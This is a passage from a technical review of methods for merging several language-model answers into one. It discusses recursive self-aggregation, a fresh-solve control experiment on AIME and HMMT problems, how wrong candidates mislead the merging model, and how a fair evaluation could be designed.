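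Much of the benefit of merging answers seems to come from using different models. When Khairi and colleagues produced training data from the answers of five models, merging them gave a win rate of 65.4%, against 61.0% for picking one. With five samples from a single model, DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 59.0% and 58.9%. On factual questions about geography, merged answers were right 58.6% of the time and best-of-5 answers 49.8%. Command A, which did the merging, got only 40.5% right when it answered alone. This is good evidence that the candidates helped, although a vote among the five models might have raised accuracy as much.

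Merging requires a capable model. Small models did poorly, and replacing a 27-billion-parameter model with Command A added 5.5 points. Results on school mathematics were mixed.

Merging answers also loses some points it should keep. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) merged answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 to 100 research questions. One model call organised the claims in the three answers and a second wrote the final text. The final answer covered 51.1% of the required points that exactly one of the three answers had covered, compared with 43.7% for a simpler one-call merge and a third for an answer picked at random from the three. The merged answers scored 71.0 overall, only 0.5 above Claude Opus 5 alone, and the margin of error on that difference includes zero.

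### Merging over many rounds

Recursive self-aggregation (RSA), the method of Venkatraman and colleagues, repeats the merge and uses a single model throughout:

1. Sample N solutions to a problem.
2. Draw N random groups of K solutions from this pool.
3. For each group, show the model the problem and the K solutions, and ask for an improved one. The N new solutions replace the pool.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return one solution from the final pool at random.

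With N = 16, K = 4 and ten steps, RSA generates 160 solutions. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy in percent. HMMT is a mathematics competition like AIME, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and SuperGPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge.

| Method | Solutions generated | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1 | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
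| Keep samples the model judges correct | 160 | 48.2 | 32.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 |
| Majority vote | 160 | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 48.2 |
| Self-refinement, ten steps | 10 | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| One merge of four samples | 5 | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| RSA | 160 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

RSA clearly beats voting on HMMT, by about four problems in thirty. It leads by one or two problems on AIME and is slightly behind on SuperGPQA. Both methods generate the same number of solutions, but RSA uses more computation. Each merge takes four solutions as input and produces one, so it processes roughly five times as many tokens as a plain sample. More votes would probably not have closed the gap on HMMT, though, because a vote over 160 samples is already stable. The comparison also omits trained reward models, so it doesn't show how RSA would do against best-of-N with a good scorer.

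Venkatraman and colleagues also tracked Pass@N, which is Pass@k for the whole pool. In mathematics, Pass@N stayed about level from step to step while the pool's average accuracy rose towards it. Pass@N would have risen if merging had often produced a right answer from a pool with none, so most of the gain in mathematics seems to come from right answers spreading through the pool. This is closer to selecting answers than to assembling correct parts. On LiveCodeBench, Pass@N fell by 6 to 8%, so merging sometimes lost the only working program.

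Training can make a model better at merging candidate answers. In *From Drafts to Answers*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to turn several drafts into one answer. Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen by reinforcement learning on prompts that included four candidate solutions. This improved RSA's results on four of five tasks, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on the problems alone worsened them on four of the five.

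### The fresh-solve control

A model that merges candidate solutions also gets another attempt at the problem. If it reads four wrong solutions and writes a right one, it may have combined their correct steps, or it may have ignored them and solved the problem from scratch. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, distinguishes these possibilities by giving the same model the problem without any candidates, using the same settings and output limit.

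The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the 30 AIME and 30 HMMT problems from 2025. Farmanfarmaian sampled many solutions to each problem and built 472 sets of four, sorted by how many were right. Each solution ended at its first answer, under a header that repeated that answer. Voting returned the most common answer in the set. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over problems.

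| Right candidates in the set | Merging | Fresh solve | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

The fresh solve never sees the candidates. Its accuracy differs between rows because harder problems yield more wrong solutions.

When all four candidates were wrong, the merged answer was still right 15.5% of the time. This is not evidence of recombination, because the model scored 12.3 points higher when it solved the problem afresh, without the candidates. When at least two candidates were right, merging scored 29.0 points higher than a fresh solve. Voting did better still, at 96.0%, and needed no further generation.

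Farmanfarmaian calls the difference between voting and merging inconclusive. The two methods differed on only 14 problems, and voting did better on ten of them. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 18% of the time. Still, the result gives no reason to merge candidates when several of them agree on the right answer.

Merging would be most useful when only one candidate answer is right, because a lone right answer usually can't win a vote. In these cases, the merged answer was right two thirds of the time. That is an average gain of 24.2 points over a fresh solve, but the gain varied too much across problems to be statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.076). A perfect scorer would reach 100% on these sets, but Farmanfarmaian did not test a reward model, so it is unknown whether merging would beat best-of-N here.

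### How far the result reaches

The 472 sets come from 60 problems, and sets from the same problem aren't independent, so the statistical test counts problems rather than sets. All-wrong sets came from 55 of the problems, but merging and the fresh solve differed in accuracy on only about 20. The loss was narrowly significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.0236 against a threshold of 0.025. The threshold was strict because Farmanfarmaian had added HMMT after seeing an ambiguous result on AIME. The rule for adding it was fixed beforehand, but the correction for doing so was chosen after the data came in.

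Farmanfarmaian later generated new answers for the same 472 sets and scored both the first and last answer in each response. The loss on sets with only wrong candidates was 11.8 points by the first answer and 15.9 by the last. The gain on sets with two or more right candidates was 29.0 points by the first answer and 24.2 by the last. Both effects are therefore probably real for this model on these problems, though their size is uncertain.

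The study doesn't show that merging is harmful overall. It covers one small model, two mathematics competitions and a single merge, without any training for the task. The candidates also ended at their first answer, so they left out anything that came later, including any self-corrections. For a version of the model trained to reason, only three problems had sets in which every candidate was wrong, too few for a conclusion. Farmanfarmaian built the groups deliberately, so their sizes don't reflect how often each case occurs in practice.

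That last point largely reconciles the study with RSA. Taking the averages at face value, merging beats a fresh solve unless roughly two thirds or more of the sets contain only wrong answers. Qwen solves 44% of AIME problems at the first attempt, so many of its natural sets contain a right answer. This is consistent with Venkatraman and colleagues' test, in which a single merge raised its accuracy to 56.5%. Merging does harm on the problems the model usually gets wrong.

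### What the wrong candidates do

The model may do worse because it copies wrong answers from the prompt. On AIME, when every candidate was wrong, 84.5% of the wrong merged answers matched one of the candidates. But 37.1% of the wrong fresh answers also matched one, because the model often repeats its own mistakes. On HMMT, the figures were 89.2% and 50.6%. Copying may not be the whole explanation, since problems with more matching didn't show significantly larger losses.

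Farmanfarmaian also moved each candidate's final answer to a separate field, so that it could be changed without changing the reasoning. Putting a different wrong value in the field made the model 6.8 points more likely to give that value (95% interval 2.3 to 11.8). But hiding the value didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because the answer often remained visible in the reasoning.

One test replaced the candidates with solutions to other problems, matched for length. Accuracy was 16.4 points lower than when the model solved the problem from scratch. Accuracy was 4.5 points higher with wrong solutions to the right problem than with these irrelevant ones, but the interval includes zero (−1.8 to 11.8). Much of the damage may come from having any long set of worked solutions in the prompt. Of the model's 192 wrong answers in this test, 104 matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems.

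Another possible explanation is that the model reasons less when it can see candidate answers. On all-wrong sets, it read about 18,700 tokens and wrote 1,700 when merging, but wrote 8,300 when solving the problem afresh. That difference alone could lower accuracy on problems that need long reasoning. Farmanfarmaian didn't test this, but a simple test would be a prompt that requires a full solution before the candidates appear.

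The model can combine partial answers, at least in an artificial task where the right answer was the sum of two numbers and two wrong candidates each supplied one of them. Merging the candidates solved 76.7% of these problems, while solving from scratch solved none. On the competition problems, the correct parts of the solutions seem to matter less. When at least two candidates were right, showing only the candidates' answers worked as well as also showing their reasoning, provided that the last answer in each response was the one graded.

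### A model's own earlier errors

A model that works through many steps reads its own earlier output, so its wrong answers also build up in the prompt. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models carry out long series of simple steps, such as adding numbers to a running total. When the researchers put errors into the record of earlier steps, the models made more errors in later ones. This happened with larger models too, but not with models that reasoned at length before each step.

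Their result fits Farmanfarmaian's, since Qwen3-4B-Instruct has no separate reasoning phase either. It also suggests that wrong candidates could harm current reasoning models less, but Farmanfarmaian's fresh-solve test of a reasoning-trained version had too few sets in which every candidate was wrong to settle this.

### Mistakes that come with a label

In all of these experiments, the model read wrong answers without being told that they were wrong. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, tested the opposite case, using prompts with example mathematics problems that each had a wrong answer and the correct one. Some prompts also included an explanation of the mistake. Models did better on average without the explanations, and this held across model sizes. Pairs of wrong and right answers also helped more than additional, more varied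 examples with right answers only. The second result matters more here because it shows that the benefit wasn't just due to a longer prompt.

Gao and Das (2024), in *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, found explanations useful for a different purpose, conveying a style that is hard to describe. They showed the model good and bad examples of the kind of response a user wanted, and had it write its own analysis of them before it answered. This worked better than ordinary examples on data from StackExchange and Reddit. Someone's preferred tone may need to be put into words, while a wrong step in arithmetic may be clear enough beside the correct one.

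Wrong answers helped in Alazraki and colleagues' prompts and hurt in Farmanfarmaian's, so their presence alone can't explain the difference. They can also help without an explanation, at least in mathematics. The label is the most likely cause, but the evidence doesn't isolate it. Alazraki and colleagues' mistakes came with the right answer and belonged to other problems, whereas Farmanfarmaian's were presented as possible answers to the current one. TPO's comparison with plain revision doesn't isolate the label either, because its baseline drops both the rejected answer and the label.

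Labelling answers to a current problem as right or wrong requires a checker. If the checker rejects all four candidates, the prompt could list their answers as wrong and ask for a different one. Software could also exclude those answers without listing them in the prompt, by having the model solve the problem afresh and sampling again whenever its answer matches a rejected one. In Farmanfarmaian's data, between a third and a half of the wrong fresh answers repeated a rejected one. Removing these repeats would raise the accuracy of fresh answers from 27.7% to around 40%, if the model's other answers kept their proportions. A prompt that lists the mistakes should therefore have to exceed that accuracy before anyone credits the model with learning from them.

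### A fair test of merging

A fair test would use unfiltered batches of samples, so that all-wrong batches occur as often as they do in use. The same model would write both the candidates and the final answer. For each batch, researchers would compare an answer merged from the candidates, a new answer written without seeing them, a majority vote, and the candidate picked by a good reward model. They would also try two more versions of the merging prompt, one that marks the wrong candidates as wrong and one that also explains the errors, to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text.

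The methods should also use equal numbers of tokens. On Farmanfarmaian's all-wrong sets, a merge processed about 20,500 tokens, counting reading and writing, and a fresh solve about 8,500. One merge therefore uses as many tokens as 2.4 fresh solutions, which could be added to the vote. But the merge took only 14 seconds, compared with 56 for the fresh solve, because reading is much faster than writing. A user waiting for an answer may reasonably prefer the merge at the same accuracy, so the test should report time as well.

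Evaluations should report results separately for batches with zero, one, and several correct candidates, along with the overall average. Developers can use the average to choose a method, because they don't know in advance which kind of batch a prompt will produce. The separate results show whether merging produces correct answers that no candidate contained or only picks out correct answers already among the candidates.
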